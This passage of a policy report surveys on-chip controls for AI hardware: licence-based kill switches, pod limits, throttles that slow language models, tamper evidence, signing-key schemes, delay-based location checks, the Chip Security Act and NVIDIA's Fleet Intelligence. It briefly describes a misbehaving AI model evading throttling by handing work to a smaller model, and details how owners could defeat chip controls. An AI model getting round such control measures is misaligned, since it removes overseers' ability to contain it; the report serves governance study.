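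Chips could enforce the limit by encrypting everything they send and sharing the keys only within the pod. They would also have to check for unauthorised changes and stop working if they found any. But chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list securely admitting replacements as an unsolved problem. They describe an alternative, the adjustable cap, in which each chip verifies the identity of the others and communicates with only a certain number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number later. This is more flexible, but an attacker could also target the instruction that raises the cap.

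Progress in training over slow links weakens both versions. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step. If the link between the groups is slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers pods whose outside links are slow enough to make large training runs about 100 times slower. Developers can avoid much of this slowdown by letting each pod train alone for 100 steps before averaging the results. If waiting caused the whole slowdown, the pods would wait once every 100 steps instead of after every step, and the run would take only about twice as long as with no limit.

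*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs but sees only a modest near-term benefit in fixed sets of chips. It cites Google DeepMind research on training with about a hundredth of the usual communication.

A regulator could respond by making the outside links slower still. Text needs little capacity. At four bytes a token, a pod that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out only 400 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take nearly six days, so even occasional averaging would be very slow. But loading a new model of that size would take just as long, and the pod could barely handle video. A very strict limit might therefore suit a pod that serves text from one model for months, but not a research cluster.

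Fixed sets also have a weakness that licences do not. An owner who wants to use 10,000 unlicensed chips has to unlock all of them. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who wants to join 10,000 chips in separate pods might need to compromise only a few devices and use them as bridges, because only the averaged results need to cross between pods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests cameras inside data centres, which could help confirm that nobody had changed the connections.

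### Slowing the reading and writing of text

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton, proposed throttles that would slow language models by a chosen amount and mostly spare other programs. They were concerned about a different adversary, a capable AI model that misbehaves on a chip whose owner is honest, and they offered the throttles as an alternative to shutting down the whole chip on suspicion.

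The throttles rely on how a language model handles a request. The model first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. In both phases, the GPU fetches weights and other data from its large main memory through a cache, a smaller and faster memory on the chip.

- **Reading a prompt** involves thousands of tokens at once, so the GPU uses each piece of data many times. If the cache is too small to hold the pieces, the GPU has to keep fetching them again from main memory. A longer delay (latency) in the cache does little harm, because the GPU has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits.
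- **Writing an answer** involves only one new token at a time for each user. The GPU does little work with each piece of data and rarely needs it again soon, so a smaller cache makes almost no difference. But there is not enough other work to fill the waiting time, and a longer cache delay holds up the answer.

The group tested ten possible throttles on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The simulated GPU ran typical calculations from three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The table gives the results for the four throttles the group selected, with the resource cut to one eighth of normal or, for latency, the delay increased eightfold. A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one binary digit.

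| What the throttle changes | Loss of speed in reading | Loss of speed in writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate of cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to the working memory in each core | 63% | 17% | None |

Each throttle switches within one clock cycle, but its full effect can take longer. In the tests of prompt reading, speed settled after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Limiting cache size took the longest, because the blocked parts of the cache remain useful until new data replaces their contents. On an A100, 80,000 cycles last only about 57 microseconds; the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be an error.

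Six programs for other purposes, such as graphics and scientific computing, generally slowed much less than the language models. The exception was a simulation program that relies heavily on each core's working memory. Switching off some cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

The best throttle depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. The cache latency throttle works best on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the changeover at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. An authority could apply several throttles at once, but their effects usually overlap, so two that each halve the speed will typically leave the chip running at more than a quarter of its original speed. The study did not cover training. The group expects similar results on newer GPUs but did not test them.

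After an 80% loss of speed, a model that normally writes 600 tokens a second would still write 120, much faster than a person reads. The slowdown could give investigators time to stop a cyberattack, but it would not keep a user from getting a single dangerous answer. A user with five times as many chips could make up the lost output. A model could also hand the work to a smaller, faster one. Ma and Forzani count that as a success because the smaller model is less capable, but this helps only if the harm requires the stronger model.

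The study does not specify who or what would detect the danger. A detector on the chip could do it, but that would require a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed command, which an adversary could try to block like any other "off" command. The paper also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. That is reasonable for a misbehaving model in a well-guarded data centre, but preventing such tampering is the main difficulty with smuggled chips.

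### Precision, added hardware and readiness

FlexHEGs offer the most precise control because they could apply a rule to the total computation used to train a model, the measure governments have usually used to define large training runs. A fixed set can only limit that total indirectly, and it becomes less effective as training methods change. The Princeton throttles can distinguish language-model work from most other work, but they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

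The throttles need by far the least hardware. At about 25 transistors per flip-flop, the largest of them adds fewer than 300,000 transistors, compared with 400 million for Petrie's 10,000 security blocks. This comparison overstates the throttles' advantage, because most of Petrie's transistors check signatures and resist physical attack, and the Princeton figure covers neither. A fixed set might need new encryption circuits on the chip's fastest links. A flexHEG needs those circuits too if it guards each chip separately. It also needs the enclosure and a guarantee processor, which can ideally do about 1/192 of the work of a recent NVIDIA GPU so that it can recheck samples of the results.

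Throttles use simple, well-understood circuits, but they may not be the quickest option to deploy because only a chip designer can add them, and only to new chips. An interlock in the network controller could go into existing servers, and Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that a well-funded project might deploy one in two to four years if it was easy to integrate. Fixed sets could start sooner with the cluster-management software that operators already use, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software would withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it.

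The designs can also work together. A flexHEG could enforce a fixed set by giving decryption keys only to approved chips. A chip could also run throttled by default and reach full speed only with a current licence, so an adversary would no longer benefit from blocking the authority's messages.

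## Tampering by the chip's owner and abuse of the switch

A kill switch can fail because the chip's owner defeats it, or because someone uses it to stop a chip that should be running. Engineers have to guard against both, but a measure that prevents one often makes the other more likely.

### What different owners could attempt

How many chips an owner needs to unlock depends on the purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that breaking rules on training would take many chips, while a few might be enough to run a forbidden model and one might be enough to steal a model's weights. Ansari divides potential attackers into three tiers: commercial evaders, well-funded groups and states.

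Commercial evaders are companies that want to avoid the cost of licences or reporting. They would mostly look for mistakes in software, such as a flaw in the code that checks licences. A flaw that unlocks one chip will usually unlock every chip with the same firmware. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and secure boot, which the H100 already has, can in principle stop these companies. A chip maker can also fix firmware mistakes with an update, which it can't do for mistakes in the circuits.

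Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack the chip with commercially available equipment. They might try to extract its secrets or make its licence check malfunction. Ansari expects them to do this selectively, not on an industrial scale, and considers protection good enough if tampering costs more than obeying the rules.

That standard works only for owners who can choose to comply. A company that export controls prevent from buying chips will compare the cost of tampering with what it would lose by going without them. The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design is a secret project with about $1 billion. The design aims to prevent misuse on the scale of 10,000 chips, and such a project could spend $100,000 on unlocking each one.

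States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, map its circuits and alter them. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, because one hidden flaw could affect a whole production run. Ansari's standard for defending against states is that tampering should leave evidence that others can find later.

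### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

An owner can alter a tamper-evident device, but not secretly, whereas a tamper-proof device would resist every attempt to alter it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines "tamper-evident" as "impractical to discreetly disable or undermine" and calls for random inspections of any device that is not also tamper-proof. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements through inspections and cannot switch off a country's nuclear plants.

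Random inspections are good at finding large-scale tampering. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips has altered 1,000 of them. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is about 3%.

The same reasoning applies to sabotage in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices and a more than 99.9% chance of catching a batch of 10,000. They would also distribute devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not buy up the altered batch. These figures assume that examiners can recognise a sabotaged chip. If the flaw is in the approved design, every chip will match that design and pass inspection.

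Tamper evidence helps much less against smuggling, which was the original reason for the proposals. Inspectors can't visit a chip if they don't know where it is, and a smuggler has no reason to care about a broken seal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but notes that they need separate enforcement because they only help detect violations. A smuggled chip has to resist tampering without any inspection, or disable itself when someone tries to tamper with it.

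Current products fall short of that. According to Ansari, RAND found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". These features are meant to keep a cloud provider's customers from interfering with one another. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, likewise describes protection against other software on a shared computer, including the operating system. It claims this protection only for up-to-date machines whose configuration someone has verified.

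Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the protected areas of Intel's processors, according to Ansari. Petrie and Aarne report that someone broke an older IBM security device, but that nobody has publicly broken the four devices that hold the highest American rating. They could not estimate how much it would cost a state to break into one of these four. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what AI security most needed. A tamper-proof hardware module for model weights, which engineers had yet to design and build, ranked eighth in importance.

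### Is there room for protection in 40,000 transistors?

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to harden each of the small security blocks in Petrie's design. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that circuits need extra parts to hide secrets and detect interference, and that these parts use chip area, power and design effort. The blocks also have no shared barrier. A sealed enclosure would let designers concentrate the defences in one place, although an attacker would then have only one barrier to break.

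This objection is stronger for the alternative types of block that share a secret with the authoriser, because they need protection against both interference and disclosure of the secret. Petrie's main type holds no secret, but it still needs protection against interference.

Hardened blocks are unlikely to take up too much of the chip. If hardening tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would need 1.2 billion transistors, or 1.5% of the H100's total instead of 0.5%. It is much less certain whether the hardened blocks would withstand an attack, because nobody has made any to test.

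### Who holds the signing keys

A thief who steals the signing key can issue any number of valid licences but cannot turn chips off, because a dead-man's switch has no "off" command. To stop someone else's chips, an attacker has to keep licences from reaching them.

Petrie recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. The batches would have to be quite small to meet the design's goal. If a million chips were divided into 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. Limiting the loss to 10,000 would take 100 keys, and someone would have to guard them all. The main design also builds the public key into the circuit, so the authoriser could not replace a stolen key on chips already sold.

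The other main remedy is to require several independent parties to sign each licence. This makes theft harder but can also make it easier to stop honest owners' chips. The table shows the trade-off for seven key holders.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal to unlock chips | Holders who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop all the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 |
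| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to disable a chip. Ansari says that Petrie and others have also proposed requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. The first arrangement protects owners well but is nearly useless for export controls. If China were one of the states, it could license every chip smuggled into China. Requiring every government's approval would prevent that, but it would also let any one government shut down everyone's chips.

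### Lost keys and broken connections

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, chips would stop permanently as their last licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup is another target for thieves, so the authoriser has to protect all of them as carefully as the original. With the public key built into the circuit, nobody could appoint a new authoriser for existing chips if the old one collapsed.

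Petrie's blocks need new licences whenever the chip restarts, so licences that last for days help when a connection fails but not after a power cut. If a storm or an attack cut off both power and communications, the chips would stay off after the power returned until someone restored the connection or fetched licences by hand.

The stored licences in Petrie's firmware design can avoid this, but they make shutdown slower. A data centre that runs a hospital's systems might reasonably get stored licences when others do not, though someone would have to decide which data centres qualify.

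### Insiders and governments

An employee of the authoriser could secretly license smuggled chips or refuse licences to a customer. Requiring signatures from several organisations makes it harder for one employee to issue a false licence. This requirement protects the customer from a wrongful refusal only if the other organisations can approve a licence when one refuses.

Insiders at a chip designer could do more lasting harm by adding a hidden function. Aarne and Petrie recommend that designers publish the design and justify every choice to suspicious partners. They mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and warn that hidden weaknesses in physical defences may be even harder to find.

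Rival blocs of countries could instead each supply a security processor for the device, which would lock itself if the two processors produced different results. A bloc could then not cheat just by hiding a function in its processor. However, either bloc could lock the device by making its processor produce a wrong result. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may give saboteurs another way to stop a chip.

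A government might also order the authoriser to withhold licences for political reasons. Several signatures offer no protection if one government can command all the signatories, so they would have to be in different countries. Aarne and Petrie warn that licences issued separately for each device by the local government would give it considerable power over individual users. They suggest several limits on that power:

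- Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, never to people's personal communication devices.
- Sufficiently small clusters with slow outside connections could always run, whatever the authorities decided.
- A location rule could replace individual licences, so that an authority could shut off a region but not single out a user within it.

The limits would protect a small research group better than a company that trains large models, because the company needs the chips that an authority could still disable. An authority could also punish a whole region to reach one opponent there.

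Shared control can also be abused. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to unlock its own chips and then refuses to approve any change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound by restrictions it no longer obeys. They think even the possibility of this could lead important states to reject a shared-control agreement.

Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Its supporters still have to settle how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when a signatory does not answer. If a run requires five of seven signatures, three signatories can block it by refusing or by failing to answer.

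### Is the switch itself a vulnerability?

Critics argue that building a kill switch into a chip creates a new danger. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a mainly political and commercial case against them. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls on-chip governance, at the very least, a "government-mandated security vulnerability". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but its arguments still need an answer.

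NVIDIA condemns secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Petrie and colleagues also reject secrecy and would publish the design of flexHEG, their sealed guard processor, so NVIDIA's objection to secrecy does not apply to it.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. A buyer could knowingly accept the switch at the time of sale but could not remove it later, because a removable switch would not stop a determined owner. NVIDIA contrasts this with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. Its own tracking software is optional for most customers, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must now join the tracking programme to become official partners.

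NVIDIA's main technical objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. This applies fully to a chip that obeys one company's "off" command, because anyone who stole that company's key could disable chips around the world. Petrie's design has no such command. It can also divide control among several key holders and use several kinds of block, so that one stolen key need not be enough even to unlock the chips.

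Even with divided keys, every chip would still depend on the authoriser's service, and a design flaw in the blocks could affect all of them at once. Somebody would have to keep issuing licences for chips that would otherwise keep working even if their maker went bankrupt or their government was at war. NVIDIA is therefore right that the switch adds a new way for a chip to fail.

NVIDIA also points out that CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and game consoles use its GPUs. The proposals focus on AI chips in data centres, so they leave out most of these devices. But hospitals and public services rent data-centre chips, so a mass shutdown could still affect them.

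**Earlier backdoors.** NVIDIA points to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Ball cites a more recent case, in which Chinese hackers got into American telecommunications networks at least partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps.

Both systems gave access to private communications. Stealing the key to a simple licence switch would not expose anyone's data. FlexHEG is much more like those two systems, because its guard processor can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. A hidden flaw in that processor could expose a company's models and its customers' data.

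**Surveillance.** Ball fears that on-chip governance could let a government monitor all AI computing on the chips. Petrie's blocks only count operations, which does not require knowing what the owner is computing. Aarne and Petrie reply that flexHEG users would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse.

Castro notes that under the CNAS proposal, operators who declined to report on their use of chips could be denied licence renewals. If an authority can make licences conditional on disclosure, the user's right to refuse gives little protection, and distributing the keys among signatories helps only if they disagree about what to demand.

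Castro argues that other countries, including close American allies, would resent a mechanism that let the US government shut down their computing. American officials have themselves objected to Chinese-made cranes and internet-connected cars because China might disable them remotely. Castro also expects the switches to make American chips more expensive and less competitive without benefiting customers.

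In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 Business Standard column, Sharma found no widely documented case of a chip company admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. Buyers might be wary of this power even if nobody had used it. A licence that any of several states could issue would answer much of this objection, because Washington could no longer disable chips on its own. But American officials would lose the control over smuggled chips that motivated the kill switch.

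So far, the political interest is in a switch to enforce American export controls. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans a bill for early 2027 that would let a chip run only with a valid licence, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report. If American officials alone controlled those licences, Castro's objection would apply in full.

Ball adds that further controls would give rival countries another reason to develop their own chips, and could push some AI use into an underground market. Distributing the keys might reassure buyers who fear the US government, but not those who object to any outside control. Those buyers could buy chips without a switch, if another country made them, or run small models on consumer hardware.

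## Tracking where chips are, and the laws that ask for it

American officials approve the export of an AI chip to a particular customer in a particular country, but they have few ways to check afterwards that it stayed there. In December 2025, TRT World reported that US prosecutors had accused China-linked smuggling rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors into China. Location verification would let officials check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. It would not disable the chip, but an authority could use the result to decide whether the chip should keep working.

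### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could find its position from GPS signals, but its owner could feed it false ones. The main proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. The owner can make the answer slower, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
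2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature at once.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives. It then checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The server multiplies half of the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their circles.

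Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight, and network equipment and signing the reply add delays. If these factors took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 600 km away. But the server measures only the total time, so the limit it can establish is still 1,000 km.

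Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner who built a chain of radio links could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. An authority that expects determined smugglers would have to use the larger figure.

The nonce prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The owner also cannot hide a smuggled chip abroad by relaying the nonce to it through an ordinary computer near the server, because the extra distance adds delay. An owner who had extracted the chip's private key could still cheat by answering from a computer beside the server. Ansari considers the method harder to fool than GPS and treats large-scale spoofing with dedicated equipment as a theoretical concern.

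A slow reply proves little about a chip's location. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. It might be in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection, or it might have been smuggled. If a server in Kuala Lumpur received a reply within 2 milliseconds, that would rule out Hong Kong, because the chip would have to be within 200 km of the server, or 300 km if the owner had radio links.

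The authority therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is under 1% of the value of the chips in the smuggling prosecutions. It is still difficult to prove which side of a border a chip is on. If the border is 100 km away and signals travel at fibre speed, even a server beside the chip would have to receive a reply within 1 millisecond, which leaves the chip little time to compute a signature.

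### What a passed check leaves open

A successful check shows that a chip holding a particular key is within a certain distance of a server. It does not identify the person using the chip or reveal what they are computing. This matters because some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips, as The Standard explains. A chip in Malaysia training a model for a company in Beijing would pass every location check.

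American officials are dealing with rented computing separately. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, and a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over these rentals. To enforce either, it would need information about data centres' customers, which a location check cannot provide.

A smuggled chip can also fail to respond. The authority would know that the chip was missing, but not where it was or whether anyone had stolen it. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were broken, in storage or disconnected on a given day, investigators would have to distinguish any smuggled chips from 1,000 others that were also not responding.

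### Region locking

Region locking would disable any chip whose location the authority could not verify. The licence cycle described earlier could do this with one extra step. The authoriser would check the chip's location before signing each licence, and sign only if the chip was close enough to an approved server. A chip that left the approved area or stopped answering would keep working until its allowance ran out.

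A smuggler might try to get a licence in the approved country and then move the chip. Petrie's security blocks would prevent this because they need a new licence, and so a new location check, after every restart. But with Petrie's firmware design, the chip could work in its new country until its stored licences ran out.

Region locking would also stop some honest owners' chips. If a damaged cable forced traffic onto a route 1,000 km longer in each direction, the round trip would take another 10 milliseconds, and the server's estimate of the chip's greatest possible distance would grow by 1,000 km. A chip that had not moved might then fail the location check. The authoriser could accept slower replies until engineers repaired the cable, but this could also let smuggled chips pass.

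Ansari rates location checks in software as a near-term technology. Ansari says that remote disablement still needs research and development, and that the main objection to it is political.

### From Foster's plan to the Chip Security Act

The first plan to reach Congress combined tracking with a form of kill switch. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, announced that he would propose a bill on AI chips. It would have required a way to track the chips after their sale and prevented them from starting up without the proper export licence.

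The Chip Security Act included tracking but not the boot restriction. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House version on 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Foster as the bill's co-leader and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, as the lead sponsor of the Senate version. The original Senate text would have required exporters to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with.

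The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered a further version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June, is the most recent full public wording.

Each revision gave the Commerce Department more time or more discretion. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the first two versions and suspected that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines. The table also includes the June text.

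| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first security mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

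The March version directed Commerce to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires it only as far as is consistent with recommendations Commerce itself will write.

### What the June text covers and requires

The June text covers advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, in the categories that American export controls already use, as well as products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It applies only when someone exports these products, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, so chips in the United States are exempt. It also excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres, so it doesn't cover gaming cards, laptops or phones.

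Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a product to a forbidden destination. Those destinations are countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose from the following:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
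- **Company statements.** An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. The bill calls these statements attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips.
- **Location checks.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
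- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything else that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The requirement could differ by region and by company. For instance, Commerce might accept statements from an American cloud company in Germany and demand location checks from a little-known buyer in a country that smugglers use. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a data centre that knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The bill would allow surprise inspections but leave the choice to Commerce.

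If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommendations to Congress by about July 2027, publish draft rules by September and issue final rules by December. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and require everyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips to provide the information it needs. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help countries verify a treaty.

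Commerce would then study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering. The study would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale and assess whether the method would introduce new vulnerabilities. The first study would be due within two years, and Commerce would have up to two more years to act on it, so stronger protection might not become compulsory until late 2030. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found three things: that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips without them. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

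### Does the Act allow a kill switch?

The June text neither requires nor forbids a kill switch. Under one clause, nothing in the text "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing restricts a device to a certain area, so the clause also covers region locking. A separate clause uses the same wording for location checks that would need physical changes to the chip.

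The clause says only that Congress does not direct an official to do something, which is weaker than a ban. It does not stop chip makers from adding a switch voluntarily, and another clause leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. The bill also directs Commerce to study methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use" and lets it require those it finds appropriate. A future administration might argue that a licence switch is one of these methods.

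That argument would face serious difficulties. The first set of mechanisms has to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which a switch that only stops the chip cannot do. A chip company that challenged a kill-switch rule in court could also point to the clause as evidence that Congress did not intend one. The Act is therefore a poor legal basis for compulsory switches, but it could put in place much of what region locking needs. If exported chips already responded to landmark servers, an authority that later gained the power to license the chips could use those responses to decide which licences to renew.

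Foster's planned bill for 2027 would return to the part of the 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act omitted.

### The defence package in December 2026

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. In July 2026, the Senate's managers planned to add the Act and two other bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy objected to all three bills (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

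The defence bill was struggling to pass for unrelated reasons. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version a week later by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Negotiators from both chambers then worked on a combined package.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve the inclusion of the three chip bills. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed little. They described the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips, which fits the June text. Their description does not show whether the final version makes reporting diversion compulsory, but The Standard's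 summary describes notifying the government as a duty.

As of 4 December, Congress had not published the package, and neither chamber had voted on it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had taken the first procedural step on a bill that might combine the package with government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the text might appear over the weekend of 5 December, with votes the following week.

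Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good. But lawmakers can remove individual measures from the bill. In 2025, they removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, after NVIDIA led a lobbying effort against it with White House support.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress was revising the bill, NVIDIA built its own location check. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the software, which customers could choose to install. It uses the security features of NVIDIA's recent GPUs and estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations, which include the H100 and the A100.

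Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's software is better evidence that location checks are feasible, at least where the owner cooperates.

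Optional tracking does little against smuggling, because a smuggler will not install it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The rule applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool will verify the identity and location of these companies' chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

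The announcement came three days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate hearing on how the company's chips had reached China. The hearing followed media reports linking Huang to a suspected Chinese spy.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A single large AI data centre can hold that many, so most of NVIDIA's chips are probably still outside the system. The new requirement is also company policy, which NVIDIA could relax once political pressure eased. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking for every covered chip sent abroad, whichever American company designed it, and would treat violations as breaches of export-control law.

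The Act might change little for the neoclouds at first, since it accepts both location checks and site visits as mechanisms. Neither the Act nor NVIDIA's policy would stop a chip that someone had already smuggled out and disconnected. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, so NVIDIA's main sanction against a customer whose chips go missing is to refuse to sell it more chips.

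## Development time, cost and the chips already sold

NVIDIA could offer location checks quickly because its recent chips already had the necessary security features, but a kill switch that can withstand a determined owner needs new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. Firms that started at the end of 2026 would finish development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and enough chips would have the mechanisms sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

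### Where the estimate comes from, and what could shorten it

The development figure comes from CNAS's January 2024 report. It covers the work CNAS considered hardest, making chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof, and assumes a serious effort by the leading firms. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an estimate of two to four years for secure hardware, but it cites the same report, so it is not independent support.

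The work may not have started. NVIDIA, the largest of these firms, publicly opposes kill switches, and the Chip Security Act might not require stronger protection until late 2030. If firms waited until then to start, wide deployment would come between mid-2036 and the end of 2038.

Firmware could be ready much sooner. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy a working version within a year, on new chips and, through an update, on chips already sold. Later hardware could accept licences in the same format, so the authoriser would not have to set up its system twice. However, firmware alone leaves the chip open to physical attack.

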